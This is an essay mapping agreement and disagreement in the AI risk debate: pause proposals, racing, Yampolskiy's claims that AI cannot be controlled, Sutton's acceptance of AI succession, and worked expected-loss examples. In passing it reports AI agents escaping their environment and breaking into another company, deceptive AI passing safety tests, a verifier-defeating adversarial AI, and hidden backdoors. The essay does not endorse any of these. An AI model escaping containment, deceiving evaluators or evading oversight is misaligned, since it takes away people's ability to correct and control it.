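# Partial agreement in public disputes about AI risk, and methods for mapping it

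## What the parties to the AI risk dispute agree and disagree about

The public dispute over AI risk is about how dangerous advanced AI may become and what governments and companies should do about it. People on opposite sides often share much of their reasoning. For example, at the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for laws to slow the field down and make companies test their models, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland backed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, but also wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed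 by hard negotiation with China over a joint slowdown.

### What people fear and what they propose

Both sides fear losing control of AI, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not choose and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. This need not start dramatically. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its work in response. The larger fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If people lost control of such a system, it could cause an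 existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

Some participants give a number for this risk. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, gave about 50%, with no deadline, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Each figure expresses how strongly one person expects the event, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency.

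An estimate of the probability of an AI disaster also depends on assumptions about what people will do in the meantime. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This objection applies to anyone who thinks the probability can't be changed, but it is weaker against someone who means "10% if we carry on like this".

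People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still favour different policies. In *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing AI published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He put the chance of death or steep decline within a century *without* AI above 50%, so he favoured only short, carefully designed pauses. Someone who accepts the first figure but doubts the second could reasonably want a much longer pause.

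A pause halts the training of the most capable models, temporarily or indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked for an indefinite pause in November 2026, with exemptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Labs could keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

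Mandatory safety standards let training continue under conditions a regulator can enforce. Amodei would give the government power to block a model's release, or even its training. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national requirements and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was proposing a standards body, probably funded by industry, to test frontier models.

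Others want to race to lead. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." People who are very worried about AI can also favour racing. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a "plan C" that Alexander wants to keep available, in which safety-minded companies get ahead as fast as they can, then use their lead to make the technology safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as openly nationalist racing.

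Building resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or using AI to catch attacks by other AI. It is compatible with nearly every other proposal. Hendrycks, for example, would have the labs help patch critical infrastructure during a pause in AI development. Only people who think defences can keep up with AI would see resilience as an alternative to a pause.

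Finally, some people want no special rules. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that legal liability already gives each lab reason to be careful. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 comes close to this position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

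### Premises and cruxes

A conclusion is the claim a person argues for, and a premise is a claim the person states or assumes in support of it. Amodei concludes that the world should not pause AI. He states three premises: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely.

Lifland thinks Amodei's argument relies on the unstated premise that a slowdown inside the United States would be enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as saying little about other countries. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. But Amodei does list coordination with China among the steps of his plan, so he may not hold the premise, and this kind of error is possible whenever someone fills a gap in an opponent's argument.

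Metaphors also bring in unstated premises. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to slow down, while Häggström wants to stop the car. The argument for stopping depends mostly on the fog, which implies that the driver will get no warning before the edge. Amodei's tests and risk assessments make sense only if developers can see at least some dangers coming.

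A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Amodei gives one when he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. For Lifland, the crux is whether negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless. Only then would Lifland resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China. Good evidence about Beijing's intentions could therefore change Lifland's position but not Amodei's, while bad news about alignment would do the opposite. They might not actually change course, though, since a stated crux is a prediction about one's own mind.

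Partial agreement, then, means that two parties accept some of the same premises or conclusions but not all of them.

### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast transcripts, sorts premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. This helps because a method that resolves disagreements about one kind of premise can be useless for another.

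Disputes over definitions are common in this debate, and "pause" causes the most confusion. In the 2023 debate, people used the word for a six-month halt starting at once, a halt timed for just before AI became dangerous, a halt until a regulator was ready, and a total stop. The confusion has lasted. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a supporter who keeps proposing a negotiated pause with China to an opponent who keeps hearing a unilateral one. In November 2026 Alexander faced a similar complaint after he criticised campaigners who urge AI companies to stop unilaterally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that the better proposal is a conditional pause, in which a company stops training and resumes if its rivals do not follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, added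 that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look. The two sides can resolve this kind of dispute by saying exactly what they mean, though doing so may also expose a real disagreement. Irving and Alexander, for example, also disagree about whether companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than an unconditional one, and clearer definitions would not settle that.

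A present fact is a claim about how things are now, such as the length of the American lead over China. Better data can settle it. Analysts can compare the dates at which each country's models reached the same level of capability, though secret models make the comparison harder.

Some of the disagreement is about forecasts. Buterin describes one school that expects AI to remain, for now, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and another that thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Time will show which school is right about that, but the most important forecast in the dispute concerns an event that may leave nobody alive to check it. People therefore have to look for earlier signs that the two schools predict differently.

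Some of the disagreements are about causal claims, or what leads to what. For example, one old argument against a short pause is that computer hardware would keep improving while training stopped, so AI would leap forward when the pause ended instead of advancing in steps that researchers could study. Research and well-chosen tests can narrow such disagreements, but nobody can compare the world with a pause to the same world without one, so people build models. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland's group modelled the effect and found that, under generous assumptions, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. Still, critics can now dispute particular assumptions in the model, which is better than trading hunches.

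Value premises concern what is good or bad, and how much. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts that AI poses an existential risk but opposes a pause, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of too much regulation tiny compared with those of too little. The parties cannot use data to choose between these rankings, but they can bargain, or one side can restate its case in terms of something the other already cares about.

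Even this disagreement is partly about forecasts. wolajacy expects that a pause would scare off investment and that progress would be hard to restart, whereas Grace thinks a very long halt is unlikely. If Grace is right, a person could share wolajacy's values and still support a pause. Most real claims are mixed in this way. Amodei's word "infeasible" depends largely on a forecast of what other governments would do, although it sounds like a statement about the present.

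### How agreement can be partial

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Same premise, opposite policy | Amodei and Lifland both fear loss of control; Lifland wants a pause and Amodei rejects one. |
| Different premises, same policy | Huang and Bessent both oppose slowing down, Huang because markets already reward safety and Bessent because China would pull ahead. |
| Same near-term forecast, different long-term one | Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman expects the labour market to recover by itself; Dalio expects lasting damage without a deliberate plan (Koçak and colleagues). |
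| Same long-term forecast, different near-term one | Two people expect superintelligence eventually. One thinks it may be under three years away, and the other expects a slower, industrial-scale change first. |
| Agreement only if some event occurs | If talks with China fail, Lifland would accept continued development at the slowest pace that keeps the lead. |

These combinations of agreement and disagreement change differently over time. An alliance between people with different premises can break as soon as one premise fails. For example, if China agreed to a verified pause, Bessent's stated reason for racing would disappear, but Huang's would not. Such an alliance can also be deliberate, as when two groups with opposed forecasts issued a joint statement. If two people disagree only about the near term, time may settle the disagreement, unless the policy they disagree about cannot wait.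 If they share a worry but want opposite policies, more evidence that the worry is justified may not resolve their disagreement.

### Locating a disagreement and changing a view

A method for handling disputes about AI risk might identify what the parties disagree about, change their minds, or change the minds of people watching. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

The 2023 debate on pausing AI located the disagreement fairly well, although by Astral Codex Ten's account most participants stated their positions and did not debate further. David Manheim, who had argued for a pause until regulators were ready, concluded that misleading terms had caused much of the disagreement and that nearly all the remaining differences concerned predictions rather than values. One opponent's comparison with nuclear weapons persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get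 than he had thought, and another participant persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He did not report that he now wanted a different policy. Nobody asked readers for their views before and after the debate.

Each aim needs its own test. To check that a method has found the right point of conflict, researchers can ask whether independent analysts find the same one, or whether the disputants recognise it as theirs. To show that the method changed the disputants' views, they need a record of each person's views before and after. To show that it changed onlookers' views, they need a survey, preferably with a comparison group that never saw the exchange, because opinions also change over time and in response to news. A speaker can also win over an audience through charm without identifying the point of conflict. Koçak and colleagues say their own method aims only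 to find that point, and that a map of the argument may help observers and policymakers even if the proponents never change their views.

Manheim expected the sides to agree eventually as evidence accumulated, because their differences were about predictions. Three years later, after a great deal of evidence had accumulated, people who fear AI were still arguing about what a pause meant and whether it would work.

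## How people who doubt AI can be controlled reach opposite policies

Some people who doubt that humans can control superintelligence want everyone to stop building it. Others want their own country to build it first, want humanity to accept AI as its successor, or think that safety research does more harm than good. They disagree partly because "uncontrollable" has at least three meanings. Getting from a claim about control to a policy also requires further premises about rivals, enforcement or what is worth preserving.

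### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

The strictest claim is that permanent control of AI is impossible in principle. Its best-known defender is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asked how humanity could "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concluded that it could not. He argued that people could at best build *safer* AI, which is not enough when a failure could mean extinction.

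In one of his arguments, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger would benefit from a workout. At each step the car uses more of its own judgement and the passenger decides less. People who keep control of a superintelligence may give it contradictory or malicious orders, but if they hand control over, they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety.

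This is a very high standard. People consider armies controllable even though their commanders can also give terrible orders. Yampolskiy holds superintelligence to a higher standard because, where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Yampolskiy also draws on mathematics, mainly Rice's theorem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain how it applies to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose we have a perfect "judge", a function that takes an AI's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. Suppose we also have a "verifier", a program that reads any AI's code and correctly predicts whether the judge would accept all of that AI's outputs. An adversary could then build an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on the AI's own code, misbehaves if the verifier predicts good behaviour, and behaves well if it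 predicts misbehaviour. The verifier would be wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

Melo and colleagues nevertheless think that people can build AI that is provably aligned. The theorem rules out a test that works on *every* program, but developers can choose to build only programs they can check. For example, they could run the judge on each of the AI's outputs and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default answer, so that the combined system always satisfies the judge. This only works if the AI is certain to finish computing, because the judge can't assess an answer the AI never produces. AI agents run in loops that may never end, so Melo and colleagues would force them to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also admit that the hardest part in practice is writing the judge, which would have to capture what people value.

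The theorem therefore doesn't prove that control is impossible. It isn't very reassuring either, because developers train today's large models on data instead of assembling them from parts with proven properties. A separate proof shows that perfect explicit control is impossible, but *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it as covering degenerate cases that involve paradoxes. For example, no machine can obey the order "disobey this order", but most people worry about other kinds of failure.

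Yampolskiy also chose to analyse the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier ones for later work. He quotes a more general objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer in the study of existential risk from AI. Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. The objection doesn't seem to have persuaded Yampolskiy, since the headline of a June 2026 interview, VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, puts his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.9%.

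A weaker claim is that people could learn to control superintelligence, but not before somebody builds it. Yudkowsky has said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing. He also puts the risk of extinction above 95%, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026). The two statements are consistent, because he doubts that anyone will solve the problem in time.

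Campaigners often make this weaker claim. In November 2026 Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Stop!*, a plea to everyone building frontier AI. He wrote that developers need clear evidence of safety before they let AI rapidly improve itself, and that "we are nowhere close to that mark" (Ralston, 2026). *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cited a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether its models are too dangerous. The company had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of them. This evidence concerns one company's preparations and has little bearing on how hard the technical problem is.

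Finally, some people think humans should not seek full control. Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He suggested treating some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and called it unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. He thinks people and AI could live together despite having different goals, as people mostly do. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Someone could agree with all of this and still think control is feasible.

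The difference between these claims matters most when someone proposes a pause in AI development. If control is possible but behind schedule, a pause gives researchers time to catch up. If control is impossible, a temporary pause only postpones the disaster, and preventing it would take a permanent ban. If control is undesirable, there is no reason to pause to work on it.

### What the dominance and extinction camps share

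Amadori and colleagues use experts' public statements to sort their opinions into three "doctrines". According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to neutralise every rival's defences easily and then dominate the world. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone. According to the replacement doctrine, which overlaps with the view of AI as a normal technology, AI will take over much of people's work without overturning economics or geopolitics. This doctrine is unrelated to Sutton's idea that AI may replace humanity itself.

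The dominance and extinction camps both expect superintelligence soon, and both expect progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. They also agree that nobody could control a superintelligence built before researchers had solved the alignment problem, because it would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree on one forecast, whether researchers will solve the problem in time, which the dominance camp expects them to do.

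More evidence about alignment may not settle this, because people can read the same evidence in opposite ways. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that alignment was going fairly well because developers had succeeded in getting chatbots to behave, for instance to refuse to say racist things. Others replied that a deceptive AI would also say nice things to the people with power over it. Astral Codex Ten reported that the participants never resolved this disagreement. To make progress, they would have needed a test that gives different results for an aligned AI and a deceptive one.

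Amadori and colleagues have a stake in this debate. Amadori and Miotti work for ControlAI, a campaign group, and the other two work for Conjecture, a London AI company. ControlAI asks visitors to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, to help prohibit the technology. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

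This gives them a reason to present their own fear as common ground. They write that "virtually all experts" who think superintelligence is feasible soon agree that it would be uncontrollable unless alignment is solved, but they cite a handful of writers and companies, not a survey. Their categories also fit arguments better than people. Dario Amodei, for example, appears under all three. They cite him on the race with China, list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, and treat one of his essays as an example of the replacement doctrine. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way.

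### Stop building it

The argument for a halt needs at least five premises:

1. Developers could build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody will know how to control it by then.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, because almost any goal it pursued would take energy and materials that people need.
4. Governments or companies can make a halt hold.
5. A halt would do less harm than it prevents.

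Only one of these premises is about whether people can control AI. Ralston defends the premise about costs by proposing to keep building specialised AI, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, and to spread the benefits of existing AI more widely. But even people who fear AI disagree about whether a halt would work.

Everyone in the 2023 debate doubted that AI could be controlled. Many had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, yet the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend one. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway.

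One disagreement was about whether tests can reveal that a model is dangerous. David Manheim wanted a monitoring agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. It would check new models for signs of danger, and might, for example, ask a model to hack computers or spread copies of itself. Regulators tend to block too much, but someone who thinks AI may destroy the world could welcome that. But a sufficiently deceptive AI might pass the tests and cause harm later, or be dangerous even during testing. People who expect this have a reason to prefer a total stop, which Rob Bensinger defended.

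Another disagreement was about whether safety researchers need more advanced models to experiment on. If they do, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous, and the best length is slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and still finish first. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how long the lead is. Belrose thought that theorising about alignment before interesting models existed had misled the field, and opposed any pause. Scott Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers whether they needed more advanced models, and they said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, the leading model at the time.

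Belrose also predicted that a pause would drive the least cautious researchers abroad and encourage illegal labs. Matthew Barnett worried that the pause might never end, because supposedly temporary bans, such as some on genetic engineering, had become permanent. Holly Elmore, who leads protests against AI, wanted a long pause anyway. She wrote that part of its purpose was to keep people alive "if alignment isn't going to be possible". Her argument therefore holds even if Yampolskiy is right, unlike an argument for a short pause to finish alignment research.

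Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause for more political reasons. According to Constantin, Hendrycks said at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He also thought the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, which makes it easier for politicians to discuss a pause openly. His argument assumes that politicians could pass a blunt rule after failing to pass narrow ones. They might, since a simple demand can be easier to campaign for, but the companies that blocked narrow rules would presumably fight a pause harder.

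Max Hodak's objection that a pause would require mass surveillance is about whether a pause can be maintained. Someone could make this objection whether they believe superintelligence would be perfectly safe or would kill everyone.

The best reply is that governments would not need to watch everybody. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a successful pause would cover only the most advanced models, and that states would enforce it by monitoring high-performance chips and restricting their export. Alexander added that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them, or sign them and nothing much changes, not because they lead to world dictatorship.

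This reply weakens over time as chips improve and training methods become more efficient. A model that needs a huge data centre today may eventually run on a laptop, and a government would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. When Alexander tried adding drastic limits on computing power to a forecasting tool, its predicted date for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. Barnett pointed out that a ban on AI, unlike a ban on building houses, can't have exceptions, because training a dangerous model in one country endangers all of them. So Hodak's objection is fairly weak against a pause of several years that covers the largest training runs, but strong against the permanent ban that Yampolskiy's claim would require.

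Diplomacy is a further difficulty. A 2026 scenario called *AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* dismissed the scenario's premise as absurd, though not mainly because of the technology. Alexander had answered a version of this objection in 2023, arguing that countries can begin negotiating now and sign only if enough others agree, so the claim that China would refuse is no reason not to ask. His argument answers people who think the attempt would be dangerous, but it does not make the attempt more likely to succeed.

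### Build it before a rival does

People who want to race believe that a rival will build superintelligence whatever they do, and that whoever builds it first will win decisively. They expect a small lead to grow once AI can do AI research, because the leader's systems would improve faster than anyone else's. The leader could then use them to develop new weapons, disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defend itself against nuclear missiles. It could also use or threaten force to shut down every other AI programme.

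The argument for racing also depends on a premise about control. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody can control the winning system, so it hardly matters who builds it. If control is possible but likely to come too late, racing can still make sense, but only if one's own side would be more likely than its rival to control the system. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if their own side wins and 60% if the other side wins could therefore still favor racing.

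Racing itself makes loss of control more likely because, as some members of the extinction camp argue, companies and governments that fear losing will cut corners on safety. Supporters of racing can reply with "plan C", in which the leader uses the time its lead gives it to work on safety. That works only if the leader knows how large its lead is and is willing to give it up. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman both called for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Even they, as heads of leading companies, evidently don't think competition leaves enough time for safety.

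Winning might not protect democracy either. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to overthrow their own government, and that an engineer could hide a backdoor in the system for this purpose. Most people who want democracies to win the race admit that victory is uncertain. They argue that racing gives the best chance of a tolerable outcome, which is a weaker claim than predicting victory but much easier to defend.

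Zach Stein-Perlman gave Alexander a milder case for protecting a Western lead. He argued that it would be better to have only a few leading labs, all on friendly terms, because they could coordinate more easily when AI became dangerous. This concerned him more than China's values did. If China caught up during a pause, coordination would become harder, and the United States might end the pause early. This argument supports staying ahead of China but not a race among American companies.

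### Accept AI as a successor

Sutton thinks that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he gave the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
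3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

A supporter of a pause would question whether the third step follows. Countries don't need a shared view of the world to agree on one prohibition. Manheim gave the examples of human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, which the world has restricted quite successfully. However, Sutton is talking about what will happen eventually, so a ban on AI would have to last indefinitely to prove him wrong.

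Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but was not reassured. To get from "succession will happen" to "people should accept it", Sutton needs a further premise about values. He has several reasons to welcome succession. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, and designed minds would mark a new stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. He also thinks people can choose whether to regard AI as alien or as their offspring. Finally, he considers the current state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

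Patel replied that kinship does not guarantee a good outcome. The Nazis were human too, and people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Patel also argued that being open to change was not enough, since somebody unhappy with the tsar in early twentieth-century Russia would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. Patel wanted to steer AI towards good outcomes, as parents try to give their children sound values without planning their whole lives.

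Sutton answered that most people have never had much control over the future and should not feel entitled to it. He said that people come into conflict when they try to impose their visions of the future on everyone. He also asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel said there probably aren't, but that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton seemed to accept this as a reasonable aim, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

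This is a large concession, because if change must be voluntary, people who don't want AI to succeed them can legitimately object to developers who build it anyway. Sutton also admits that succession could go well or badly, so safety research might improve the odds even if nobody can prevent succession. Yet he opposes most attempts to steer AI from above. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* that he classed pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power as forms of centralised control driven by fear. He prefers "decentralized co-operation" among researchers who pursue their own goals. It might be consistent for him to reject government control and still ask each developer to do what Patel suggests.

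His acceptance also depends on the successors being reasonably kind to humans. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control of AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who discussed the issue with Sutton in 2023, said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, usually without meaning to. Ralston compares humanity's future to the position of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends largely on people.

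### Give up safety research

The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt drew a different lesson from Yampolskiy's work in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American. Hunt argued that people will never have methods of controlling AI that are certain to work, only methods that probably work. Once AI reaches human level, Hunt warned, it could improve itself into a superintelligence almost overnight and exploit any flaw in its controls. Hunt also argued that people keep building more powerful AI because they assume someone will find a solution in time, so efforts to make AI safer "amount to enabling irresponsible development". Hunt wanted a global pause on frontier AI while the world debated what to do.

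This argument holds only if safety work speeds up AI development or makes people more willing to build AI. Hunt does not measure this effect, but there is at least one good example of it. Paul Christiano, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 50%, helped invent a technique for training AI on human feedback. The technique made AI models better at doing what people want, and also made ChatGPT possible.

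Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that the choice is between "good enough" and "not good enough". Even Yampolskiy disagreed with Hunt, because he thought research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which was better than nothing. Hunt suggested that the improvement was more likely to be from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy replied that this meant there was a chance.

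Yampolskiy's figures support a better argument for Hunt's position than Hunt's own. Suppose there is a 90% chance (an invented figure) that someone builds superintelligence if nobody does safety research, and that humanity survives if nobody builds it or if people can control it. With a 1% chance of control, humanity's chance of survival is 10% + (90% × 1%) = 10.9%. If safety research doubles the chance of control to 2%, but also makes people more willing to build superintelligence and so raises the chance that someone does to 91%, survival falls to 9% + (91% × 2%) = 10.8%. The one-point increase in the chance of building it outweighs the benefit of better control.

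The result is different for someone less pessimistic. If research raised the chance of control from 50% to 60% but also made superintelligence certain, humanity's chance of survival would still rise from 55% (10% + 90% × 50%) to 60%. Hunt's conclusion therefore depends both on control being almost hopeless and on research encouraging development.

Hunt's argument also treats all safety research alike, but some of that research, including the work by Yampolskiy that Hunt relies on, investigates whether control is possible at all. Christiano has argued that because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, a proof of impossibility would help people agree not to build one. Someone who accepts Hunt's premises could still support this kind of research, along with research into how to enforce a pause.

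### A worked pause decision

Two people who fear AI equally can disagree about a pause. In an example with invented figures, A and B measure losses from 0 (no harm) to 1 (humanity loses everything). Both put the expected loss from building superintelligence now at 0.5.

A pause has a cost even if it holds, because people have to wait for new medicines and other benefits. If it fails, someone builds superintelligence anyway. The expected loss from attempting a pause is therefore:

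(chance that the pause fails × loss if it fails) + cost of the pause

A thinks a pause has a 0.6 chance of holding, adds 0.05 to the loss whether or not it holds, and leaves the loss at 0.5 if it fails. The expected loss from pausing is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the loss from building now, so A wants to pause.

B thinks a pause has only a 0.1 chance of holding and would itself add 0.1 to the expected loss. B also thinks a failed pause would raise the loss to 0.6, because less careful developers would catch up while the careful ones waited. The expected loss with a pause is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, which is worse than 0.5 without a pause, so B opposes it.

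To find B's crux, replace B's inputs with A's one at a time:

| Change to B's inputs | Expected loss from a pause | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 | Build |
| Chance that the pause holds: 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.34 | Pause |
| Cost of the pause: 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.59 | Build |
| Loss if the pause fails: 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 | Build |

B would change position only if B thought the pause had more than a one-in-three chance of holding. If A persuaded B about both of the other inputs, the expected loss would be exactly 0.5 and B would be indifferent. B already agrees with A about how dangerous AI is, so A would do better to talk about chip monitoring and treaties.

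They might still disagree after settling B's crux. A would support a pause if its chance of holding were above 0.1, while B would need a chance above one third. If both put the chance at 0.2, A would calculate a loss of 0.45 and B a loss of 0.58, and they would still want opposite policies.

The example also assumes that a pause that holds removes the danger. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary, so suppose that someone builds superintelligence when it ends. If A thinks control is possible but needs more time, and that the pause would reduce the loss to 0.1, the total becomes 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.31, and A still wants to pause. If A agrees with Yampolskiy that control is impossible, the extra time makes superintelligence no safer, and the total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.55. A should then oppose a temporary pause, unless the extra years before the disaster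 are worth more than 0.05.

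## How people with different premises come to support the same policy

People who disagree about where AI is heading, or about what is wrong with it, sometimes support the same law. Political theorists have studied this kind of agreement for decades, because every democracy needs laws that people with different religions and moral views will obey.

### Agreeing on the action or on the principles

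The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without settling their deeper reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he gives the example of endangered species. People can vote for the same law protecting these species because they feel a duty to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

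The US Sentencing Commission reached such an agreement in the 1980s, when its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had detailed enough evidence to identify them. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed.

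Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, writes that judges who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific, and he thinks courts work well this way. It saves time and spares people from attacking each other's deepest beliefs. It also makes defeat easier to accept, since the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". But he warns that an agreement can be wrong. Past criminal sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the sentencing commission's guidelines would then have preserved.

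The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how citizens with conflicting views about the meaning of life could support the same basic principles of justice for generations. He answered that each group could find reasons for those principles within its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates this with the Second Vatican Council, which declared in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom, based on human dignity as Catholics know it through scripture and reason. An atheist could defend the same right on other grounds.

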